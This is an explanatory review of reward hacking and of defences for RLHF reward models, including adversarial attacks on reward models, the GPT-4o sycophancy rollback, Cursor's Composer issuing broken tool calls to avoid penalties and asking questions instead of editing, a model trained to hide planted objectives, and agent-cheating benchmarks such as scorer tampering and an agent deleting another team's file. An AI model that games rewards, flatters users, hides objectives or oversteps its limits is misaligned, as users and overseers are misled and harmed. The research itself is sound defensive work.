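The ordinary reward model scored higher than the paraphrase-trained one in every RewardBench category. But when each model picked the best of 64 answers, an AI judge preferred the paraphrase-trained model's choices, and it also preferred the policy fine-tuned on those choices. The paraphrase-trained model won up to 59% of these comparisons, so the test with altered answers predicted the judge's preferences better than RewardBench did. The judge, Llama 3 70B, had also written the training paraphrases, which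 may have helped that model. Wu and colleagues checked that length did not explain the result, but they did not have people judge the answers.

Tamber and colleagues got a similar result with full reinforcement learning. They compared an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model with one hardened by combined adversarial training. The two were almost equally accurate on standard benchmarks, at 66.9% and 67.1%, but an AI judge preferred the policy trained with the hardened model, by 46% to 39% with one KL penalty and by 47% to 43% with a weaker one. They had measured attack success only on 3-billion-parameter versions, so linking resistance to attacks with better policies assumes that the same recipe worked at the larger size.

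*Preference Instability in Reward Models* cites *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (2023), which found that reward models with inconsistent scores lead to worse RLHF. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not test this effect in their work on HARVE, because they never used their edited reward models to train a policy.

Both of the newer comparisons are between a reward model and an improved version of it, and the improvement may have changed more than its resistance to attack. They don't establish that a developer choosing among unrelated reward models should take the one that is hardest to fool. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork reward models of different sizes. Typos and misplaced words fooled the 3-billion-parameter model 57% of the time, compared with 86% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 84% for the 8-billion-parameter one. But they did not train policies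 against the three models, which would have tested whether the 3-billion-parameter model was also the best to train with.

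## Retraining reward models on the errors found

After finding answers that a reward model scores too high, a developer can add them to the training data and retrain the model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed this idea before RLHF was used for language models. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025), the plan was to look for cases where the reward model and human annotators disagree. The 2016 paper did not implement it, and having people check every candidate would have been expensive.

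Newer methods label most of the errors automatically. They need some way to tell that a high-scoring answer is bad, but unlike the penalties that Ye and colleagues apply to length and tone, they don't require a developer to name the flaw in advance.

### Setting two reward models against each other

Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, use a second reward model for this. Their method, Adv-RM, first rescales both models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then trains an attacking policy, which starts as an ordinary chat model, to maximise

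target's score − λ × second model's score

where the target is the reward model under attack and λ is about 10. This reward applies only to answers that the target scores above the starting model's average for the same prompt. Any other answer earns less than all of these.

Suppose λ is 10 and the average score is 0. An excellent answer that both models score at 2 gets a reward of 2 − 20, or −18. A garbled answer that the target scores at 0.3 and the second model at −2.5 gets 0.3 + 25, or 25.3. Most of the reward comes from the second model's low score, while the target's score only has to be above average.

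The researchers keep the answers with an unusually large gap between the two models' scores. They pair each with an ordinary answer that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary one as preferred. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original dataset and train a new reward model on it from scratch. They then attack the new model and repeat the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

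Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three released reward models that did well on RewardBench. They counted an attack as successful if the target preferred the attacking policy's answer and a judge preferred the ordinary one. The judges were two AI models and four people. The people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each answer.

| Reward model attacked | Success rate according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
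|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had a different flaw. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to text without punctuation. The 24% in the table probably reflects a weakness in the judge, since people rated far more of the same attacks as successful.

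Ordinary training rarely produced answers this bad. When the team trained policies against the same reward models for three times as long as was useful, people judged the policies' answers worse than ordinary ones only 18% to 24% of the time. In a similar test with a gold reward model, the overtrained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore repairs some errors that a policy might not reach for a long time, if at all.

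The experiments also clarify when disagreement between reward models is informative. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed and measured how their disagreement correlated with the gold reward. For the starting model's answers, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting quality. For the attacking policy's answers, where disagreement was much higher, the correlation was −0.70. They conclude that disagreement is a good way to find bad answers, but that penalising it throughout training, as some ensemble methods do, may mostly add noise. The attack also selects for answers to which the second model gives the lower score, which may partly explain the stronger correlation.

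### More steps before the policy gets worse

To test the repair, Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models and policies on real human comparisons. With an ordinary reward model, the policy peaked after about 80 steps. With the repaired one, it kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The paper's introduction gives the upper figure, three times as many steps without reward hacking.

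In the experiment with a gold reward model, retraining improved the best policy only slightly. The main gain was that the gold reward fell much less when policy training continued. This helps most developers because they can't tell when to stop, but a developer who already stopped at the right moment would gain little.

The method needs no new human labels, but it uses about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF (672 GPU-hours compared with 224). Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the pairs because they are too alike.

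DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model judged the real-data runs. The attack had found bad answers that the Nemotron model scored highly, and Llama 405B had often failed to mark the same answers down. The policies were not trained against these judges, so training did not specifically reward exploiting their errors, but human judges would still have been a better check.

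### Using the reward model to find its own errors

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), needs only one reward model. It starts with a language model trained on human comparisons with the labels reversed, so its answers should be reliably bad. At each step, this model proposes its most likely next tokens, and REFORM chooses among them mainly by how much reward the unfinished answer would get, with some weight on fluency.

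For the kettle question, the bad model might be about to write that the job is done once the vinegar has boiled. Its likely next words might include "quickly", "simply" and "safely". If the reward model scores "safely" highest, the program chooses it, and the finished answer sounds careful but still leaves out the rinsing step. The procedure can also produce good answers that the reward model scores too low. In that case, a model that writes good answers proposes the tokens and the program picks those with the lowest reward.

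Pathmanathan and Huang apply this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work found that such pairs influence it most. They keep a new answer only if it reverses the ranking, meaning that a bad variant outscores the original good answer or a good variant scores below the original bad one. The corrected pairs enlarge the dataset by up to about 10%. RRM, a rival method that pairs answers with answers to other prompts, made the same datasets eight times as large.

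The team then had another language model alter answers by padding them or by repeating, misspelling or capitalising harmful words, and tested the retrained reward models on the altered answers. The retrained models were more robust to these changes on average, though slightly less robust to capitalisation. On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs, and any loss of accuracy is probably small.

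The errors that matter most for reward hacking are bad answers that score too high, and REFORM's search was only about as good at finding these as simpler methods such as random edits. It was clearly better at finding good answers that score too low. Those errors can steer a policy away from good behaviour, but a policy cannot exploit them for extra reward. Gemini rated answers as slightly less harmful when the repaired reward model was used in policy training and in best-of-16 sampling.

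### Which defences carry over to other attacks

Adv-RM's second round ended when its own attack failed. Tamber and colleagues point out that its developers did not test the repaired models against other kinds of standard attack. Tamber's team trained reward models against one kind of attack and tested them against the rest.

Most of their training methods rest on a weaker assumption than Adv-RM's. If a program adds random typos to an answer, the damaged version should not score higher than the original. The training loss therefore includes a penalty

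max(0, score of damaged answer − score of original)²

multiplied by a weight that sets the strength of the training. If the original scores 1.0 and the typos raise it to 1.4, the penalty is 0.16. If they lower it to 0.7, there is no penalty. Nobody has to decide whether one answer is better than a completely different one.

The team applied this penalty to typos and misplaced words, to unrelated sentences inserted into the answer, and to token swaps chosen by using the network's gradients to find the replacements most likely to raise the score. Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), slightly shifts the numbers that represent each token, in the most harmful direction, and trains the model to rank the pair correctly despite the shift. Paraphrase training teaches the model to score an answer and its paraphrase similarly. Combined training uses all of these methods except paraphrase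 training.

The table shows how often a long search could make a bad answer outscore a good one, for 3-billion-parameter reward models with medium-strength training.

| Training method | Typos and misplaced words | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Typos and misplaced words | 67% | 88% | 96% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% | 68% | 97% |
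| PGD | 89% | 93% | 98% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| Paraphrases | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| Combined | 63% | 65% | 97% |

Training against typos also gave partial protection against gradient-guided swaps, and training against swaps gave stronger protection against typos. Training on inserted sentences helped against the other attacks too, but training against swaps did little against inserted sentences. Inserted sentences raised the ordinary model's score in 2.3% of trials. Training on inserted sentences or combined training reduced this to 0.03%, while all the other methods left it at around 2%.

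Plausible word swaps still succeeded almost as often as before, although combined training raised the average number of edits they needed from 49 to 83. Their continued success is the least encouraging result for RLHF, because plausible words are the closest of these edits to what a policy would write. The team left paraphrase training out of the combined version because it gave little protection against any of the searches.

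In RLHF, the hardened reward models kept policies closer to the starting model, and an AI judge preferred the results. With the weaker KL penalty, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model beat the starting model 55.5% of the time, and the one trained with the medium-strength hardened model beat it 57.5% of the time. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 52.5% and 55.4%.

A stronger KL penalty made the ordinary reward model's policy do worse against the starting model. This is some evidence that the improvement did not come merely from the policy moving less, and so having fewer chances to exploit its reward model, without any particular errors being repaired. Tamber and colleagues infer reduced hacking from the shorter distance and the judge's preferences. They did not measure whether a gold reward rose and then fell during training.

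### Discounting suspect rewards

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector for answers that exploit the reward model's errors, without correcting the errors themselves. The method, ARA, first trains two networks against each other. The Hacker is a language model that is rewarded for high scores from the reward model and penalized when the Auditor, a small classifier, flags its answer. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker from drifting into nonsense. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal representation of an answer as input and estimates the probability that the answer is genuine.

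The Auditor's examples of genuine answers are preferred answers from the human comparisons, which the researchers also check against a measure of correctness for the task. Its examples of exploitation come from the Hacker. A Hacker answer might deserve its high score, so the method computes a suspicion score for each one:

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C compares the directions of two changes in the reward model's internal representation, one from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer and the other from the rejected answer to the preferred answer. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

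Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.2, the suspicion score is 1.6, and the answer is a good training example of exploitation. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer looks like a better version of the preferred one, and the suspicion score is only 0.2.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy with the reward

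reward model's score × (Auditor's probability)^γ

where γ is 2 for sycophancy. On a test set of high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploitative ones 0.21. At those values, a genuine answer keeps 79% of its reward and an exploitative one keeps 4%. The multiplication only makes sense for positive scores, since it would move a suspect answer's score of −4 up towards zero.

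Beigi and colleagues tested for sycophancy by checking whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 |
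| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 |

RLHF with PPO raised the sycophancy rate by 33.5 points. Adv-RM prevented 60% of that increase, retraining on the Hacker's answers 73%, and ARA 93%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues think Adv-RM did worse because its two reward models share the biases of their training data. If both give flattery high scores, an attack based on their disagreement isn't optimized to produce it.

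They attribute the Auditor's advantage over retraining to its continuous monitoring, and call a retrained reward model a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains, so neither defence adapts at that stage. A more likely reason is that the Auditor can use information that the reward model's single score leaves out. Genuine and exploitative answers with nearly equal scores still differed in the reward model's internal representations.

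### Who decides that an answer is bad

Amodei and colleagues' plan relied on people to recognise the errors, and each newer method replaces those people with something different. Adv-RM labels an answer as worse when a second reward model gives it a low score. People checked some of its attacks, but only those on the three large released models, which the team did not retrain. If the labels used for retraining were wrong as often as those for the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model, about 200 of 1,000 added pairs would penalise answers that people would not consider worse. That could help explain why adding more pairs did harm.

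Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini and GPT-4 assess whether the new answers were still clearly good or clearly bad. They suggest having people label the answers before retraining, but did not do this themselves because of the cost. A few thousand comparisons would be a small purchase for a company that already buys human labels, and would remove much of the doubt about the method.

The best evidence for automatic labels comes from ARA. When Beigi and colleagues chose the exploitative examples with a direct measure of correctness instead of the suspicion score, the sycophancy rate was 37.2%, about the same as the 36.4% from the full method. The rate was 40.3% when they treated every Hacker answer as exploitative. Careful filtering made only a modest difference, evidently because so many of the Hacker's answers were bad. This may not hold for tasks where nobody can check the answers.

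All four teams used AI models to judge their trained policies. ARA's sycophancy result is less open to doubt than the others because the test questions have known answers, so a policy can't score well just by giving answers that appeal to the judge.

Beigi and colleagues also independently tested Adv-RM. They found that, compared with PPO, it reduced sycophancy and cut average answer length from 341 tokens to 198. However, they ran it as a competitor to their own method, so they had less reason than its developers to find its best settings. The results above for REFORM, combined training and ARA all come from the teams that developed those methods.

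### Whether robustness only saves labels

Gleave (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, argues that training a system against a learned reward model carries a high risk of exploitation, because exploiting the reward model is part of what the training rewards. Some researchers doubt that reward models need to withstand attacks at all. They object that online feedback already corrects exploitation, because people see each exploit in the policy's answers and mark it down.

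On this view, a reward model only has to be accurate for answers like those the current policy writes, so it does not matter if gibberish that no policy produces keeps a high score. If the reward model is easy to fool, training takes more rounds of feedback, so adversarial training only reduces the number of labels needed. At worst, the policy moves from one exploit to the next and never becomes useful, which is a commercial failure but not obviously a dangerous one.

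Saving labels could still matter a great deal. Suppose a policy can use any of ten tricks, such as fake citations or missing caveats, alone or together, which makes 1,023 combinations. If the reward model needs 20 comparisons to learn each combination or trick, learning every combination separately takes about 20,000 comparisons, while learning to detect each trick wherever it appears takes 200. With 20 tricks, the figures are about 21 million and 400.

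Real reward models probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and ARA gives some evidence that corrections can generalise. An Auditor trained only on length bias reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. One trained on sycophancy reduced cheating on programming tests by much less, from 61.3% to 48.2%. In Tamber and colleagues' results, resistance to one attack also carried over to some others, but hardly at all to plausible word swaps.

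Gleave accepts that online feedback helps, but warns that a policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it. This depends on how much training happens between updates. If RLHF mostly brings out abilities the starting model already has, a few updates may be enough. Teaching a new ability could take many more steps, and people may be unable to supply labels fast enough.

His other warning, that the policy may learn to trick the people giving feedback, is the more serious problem for the objection. Repeated feedback patches an exploit only if raters recognise it, and they may approve of a confident falsehood in every round. The same weakness limits adversarial training. Adv-RM's second reward model also learned from human comparisons, so it may score the falsehood as highly as the target model does. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that ARA may not catch failures caused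 by faults in the preference data. More robust reward models would not remove the need for raters who can judge the answers, or for tasks where the truth is known.

There is also disagreement about the exploits that people do catch. A policy rewarded for deceptive answers for a while might learn to hide them better instead of giving them up, though sceptics see no particular reason to expect this from a temporary error in the reward. A worried developer could discard the policy after each round of feedback, return to the previous version and train again with the corrected reward model, until raters approved of the result. The final policy would then never have been rewarded for a known exploit. This would take more labels and computing than ordinary online training, and the difference would directly measure the extra labels and computing that fragile reward models require.

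For chat models, the objection seems largely right as long as raters can see what is wrong and fresh labels arrive often. Earlier experiments with online feedback support it. Under those conditions, adversarial training looks like a way to save time and money. The objection becomes weaker as tasks get harder to judge.

### Whether each fix invites a subtler exploit

Research on image classifiers gives reason to doubt that retraining will ever remove all of a reward model's errors. Gleave writes that, to his knowledge, no machine learning system solving a non-trivial problem has withstood a well-resourced attack. One of the strongest defences he describes classified 74% of ordinary images correctly, but only 43% of images with small adversarial changes. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a defence published at a leading computer security conference. Changing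 one character reversed the direction of the attack and cut the classifier's accuracy from about 92% to 5%.

High ability does not guarantee resistance to adversarial attacks either. Gleave and his collaborators trained a program that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo 97% of the time. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Reward models are built mainly to predict people's choices, not to withstand opponents as Go programs are.

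Making reward models more robust has so far had smaller side effects than making image classifiers more robust. Gleave reports that robust classifiers are usually less accurate on ordinary images, and that protection against one kind of attack can weaken protection against another. Among reward models, REFORM lost at most 1.7 points of accuracy, and Adv-RM raised the RewardBench score from 83.3% to 84.0%. At medium strength, none of Tamber and colleagues' defences made the reward model easier to fool with the other attacks, though resistance to inserted sentences tended to weaken very slightly as PGD training got stronger.

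Adv-RM's attack failed after two rounds, but this is weak evidence about subtler exploits because a different search might still succeed. Plausible word swaps, which still worked 97% of the time after combined training, are better evidence. The errors that survived were those most like normal writing.

A subtler exploit may do less damage. An answer that must contain real content to exploit the reward model is better for the reader than one that repeats the prompt. It may also be rarer, so a policy would be less likely to find it and would incur a larger KL penalty for producing it. If retraining keeps making the reward model harder to exploit, a developer can train the policy for longer before it gets worse, as Bukharin and colleagues found.

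But subtle exploits are also harder for people to notice. Raters would have caught missing punctuation and gibberish within minutes, so removing those errors mainly saves them work. Both the retraining and the raters could miss an omitted legal caveat, and the policy would then be more likely to learn to omit such caveats, because cruder exploits would no longer raise its score.

Beigi and colleagues expect their Auditor to withstand this pressure because it trained against a Hacker that was rewarded for evading it. An ordinary policy gets no separate reward for evasion, but its reward still rises when the Auditor gives its answer a higher probability. In effect, the policy trains against a new proxy that combines the reward model and the Auditor, and it can exploit any error they both make. The Auditor still missed 8.6% of the sycophantic exploits in the team's own test.

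## What deployed systems have shown

In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users. The company withdrew the update within days and explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the posts, OpenAI had plenty of feedback, but the assistant got worse, apparently in part because of that feedback.

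### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The updated model praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

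OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

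An invented example shows how separate tests could miss this. Suppose the original reward model scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.12 points. The frank answer still scores 0.18 points higher after any one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.06 points higher after all three. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the three changes together raise the optimal policy's odds of flattering from a twentieth of the starting model's odds to nearly twice them.

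### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version, also looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the good evaluation and A/B test results, and it decided to launch the model.

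The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in A/B tests, so the test partly measured the approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against having the same people train and evaluate a model, and ChatGPT's users were in effect doing both.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although it was a known fault. Sharma and colleagues had found a bias towards agreement in preference data two years earlier, the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. But the company had not made low sycophancy a condition of release. The omission therefore does not show that tests for known faults miss unknown ones. The testers' unease is better evidence for open-ended testing, because they noticed a change that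 none of the metrics measured and that they could not yet describe.

### What millions of ratings leave out

If one in a hundred ChatGPT users left one rating a week, OpenAI would receive five million ratings weekly, about 17 times the largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' experiment. The ratings also come from real conversations with deployed models, so their coverage should be good. But neither volume nor coverage helps if the people rating the answers like being flattered.

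OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less informative, because someone whose poor business plan receives warm praise may press the button at once and discover the mistake months later. In its first post, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help only where people eventually learn that the advice was bad.

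The case is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy than about the tests. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It changed several things at once and has not reported results from training the same model with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

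The case also does not establish overoptimisation in the strict sense. The combined reward may have favoured flattery from the first training step, or the model may have improved for a while before it got worse. A record of user welfare during training would distinguish the two, but none exists. Anthropic ran simulated tests on its own and OpenAI's models before GPT-5 came out, and every model except OpenAI's o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. The new signal therefore probably amplified an existing tendency.

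### Changes in OpenAI's practice

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating faults such as deception and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers and let some users try a model early. All of these steps test the finished policy rather than adversarially testing the reward signals.

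For GPT-5, its next major model, OpenAI changed the reward by scoring answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

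The two measurements agree well, so the improvement isn't confined to the prompts in the offline test. But if the same method scored sycophancy during and after training, the model might have learned a form of flattery that the method doesn't detect, and both measurements would miss it. Ratings from people who knew what to look for would have been a useful check. This repair also depends on developers having already identified the fault.

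OpenAI warns in the same document that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders, since doing so earns a high reward. To discourage this, it gave its reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that they were. When the researchers removed the images from questions about charts, the model gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. On coding tasks with an obstacle that no one could remove, the rates were 17% for GPT-5 and 47% for o3. The two models differ in other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole difference.

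OpenAI used an AI grader with web access to check factual claims. The grader agreed with human checkers 75% of the time, and when OpenAI examined the disagreements, the grader tended to have caught errors that the people had missed. AI feedback therefore seems better on facts than on style, at least when the grader can look things up.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI has better evidence about the origin of another habit, its models' growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1.

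The habit was concentrated in replies to people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the assistant. These made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared pairs of training outputs for the same task, one that mentioned a goblin or gremlin and one that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

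This comes much closer to identifying the cause than the account of GPT-4o does, because OpenAI examined one reward signal by itself. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the reward favoured playfulness, since answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout. A cleaner test would replace "goblin" with a duller word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again, much as Wu and colleagues did with formatting. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it built the reward, which could have been a model trained on comparisons or an AI judge given a description of the personality.

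OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company suspects a loop in which the model's rewarded answers became examples for later supervised training, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. If the company is right, correcting the reward is not enough, because models would still be trained on answers that mention goblins.

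OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

Users and employees noticed the mentions of goblins before any test detected them, as had happened with the flattery. Investigators could check the reward directly once they had a word to search for, but no single word identifies a tendency to agree.

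### Looking for a hidden habit

Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise examined whether researchers could find a model's concealed objective without being told what it was. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes how the developers gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide them. One belief was that reward models rate recipes higher if they include chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. Another was that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin.

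*Diff Mining* applies a newer technique to the same exercise, comparing the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. The tokens that stood out included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and several versions of "AI" pointed to the theme that connected the beliefs. The result is encouraging because developers normally have both versions of their own model and can compare them without suspecting a particular fault. Such a comparison might have flagged "goblin" before users complained.

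Meaningful tokens are easier to recognise when the answers are already known, though. The paper highlights tokens that match known items among the 52, while an auditor would have to pick them out from the other tokens without knowing the items. "Chocolate" by itself could just as well mean that someone had added recipes to the training data.

The exercise also differs from ordinary RLHF because its developers deliberately planted specific beliefs and trained the model to conceal them, whereas GPT-4o became sycophantic by accident and openly. Finding the planted beliefs shows that an auditing method can work, but not how many deployed models have acquired a similar objective without anyone intending it.

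### New feedback every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has gone furthest in public towards continuous feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains Composer, its coding model, on users' reactions. The system collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it on a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day.

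A/B tests of Composer 1.5 showed modest gains. The model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues want fresh data partly because older data would raise the risk of overoptimisation.

Fresh feedback did not prevent reward hacking in Cursor's Composer. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls in a set format, and the training system originally discarded any example with a broken call. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. A task with a 30% chance of success then scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded example scores 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

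In another case, Cursor's Composer model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward kept favouring them however rarely the model edited, so without intervention it would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely to expose such tricks, so that each one becomes a bug report. This is fairly convincing for code, since a programmer soon finds out whether an edit was made and whether it works. But the argument depends on their condition that the reward "truly captures what users want", and in the GPT-4o update it probably didn't.

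Both faults also lay in rules for handling data and assigning rewards. Jackson and colleagues do not attribute either to a reward model fitted to preferences, so Cursor's experience is better evidence for frequent monitoring than for any claim about learned rewards. OpenAI uses live feedback more narrowly, to continuously train the router that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a question. The router learns partly from users' preferences and from when they switch models.

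### Agents that exploit their scorers

Public tests now compare how often different companies' models cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking by AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that reward hacking rates over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

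The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). An agent fails by tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

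With so few scenarios, small differences between scores mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the leading models is uncertain. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is unlikely to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests and keeps editorial control over them, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Rates also depend heavily on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran five OpenAI and Anthropic models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. The models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Most of them were older than the leading models in Gray Swan's results, and the institute counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

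None of these numbers measures the error of a reward model. The scorer in Gray Swan's test is part of the test, and the agent may never have trained against anything like it. NIST, the US standards agency, also treats reward hacking during training and loopholes in evaluations as separate problems, but notes that models may carry strategies learned through reward hacking in training over to evaluations. An agent could also learn to cheat by training on weak unit tests, even if its preference reward model were perfect.

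Two papers give some reason to suspect training of that kind. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models exploit flawed task specifications substantially more often. Developers often base such training on problems with checkable answers, where human preferences play little part. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that a model Anthropic trained on tasks known to be exploitable later tampered with its reward in simulated tests.

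A low score is equally hard to attribute to a good reward model, because it might reflect better unit tests or training specifically against cheating by agents. GPT-4o flattered users without tampering with a scorer or taking a forbidden action, so a test like Gray Swan's would probably have missed it.
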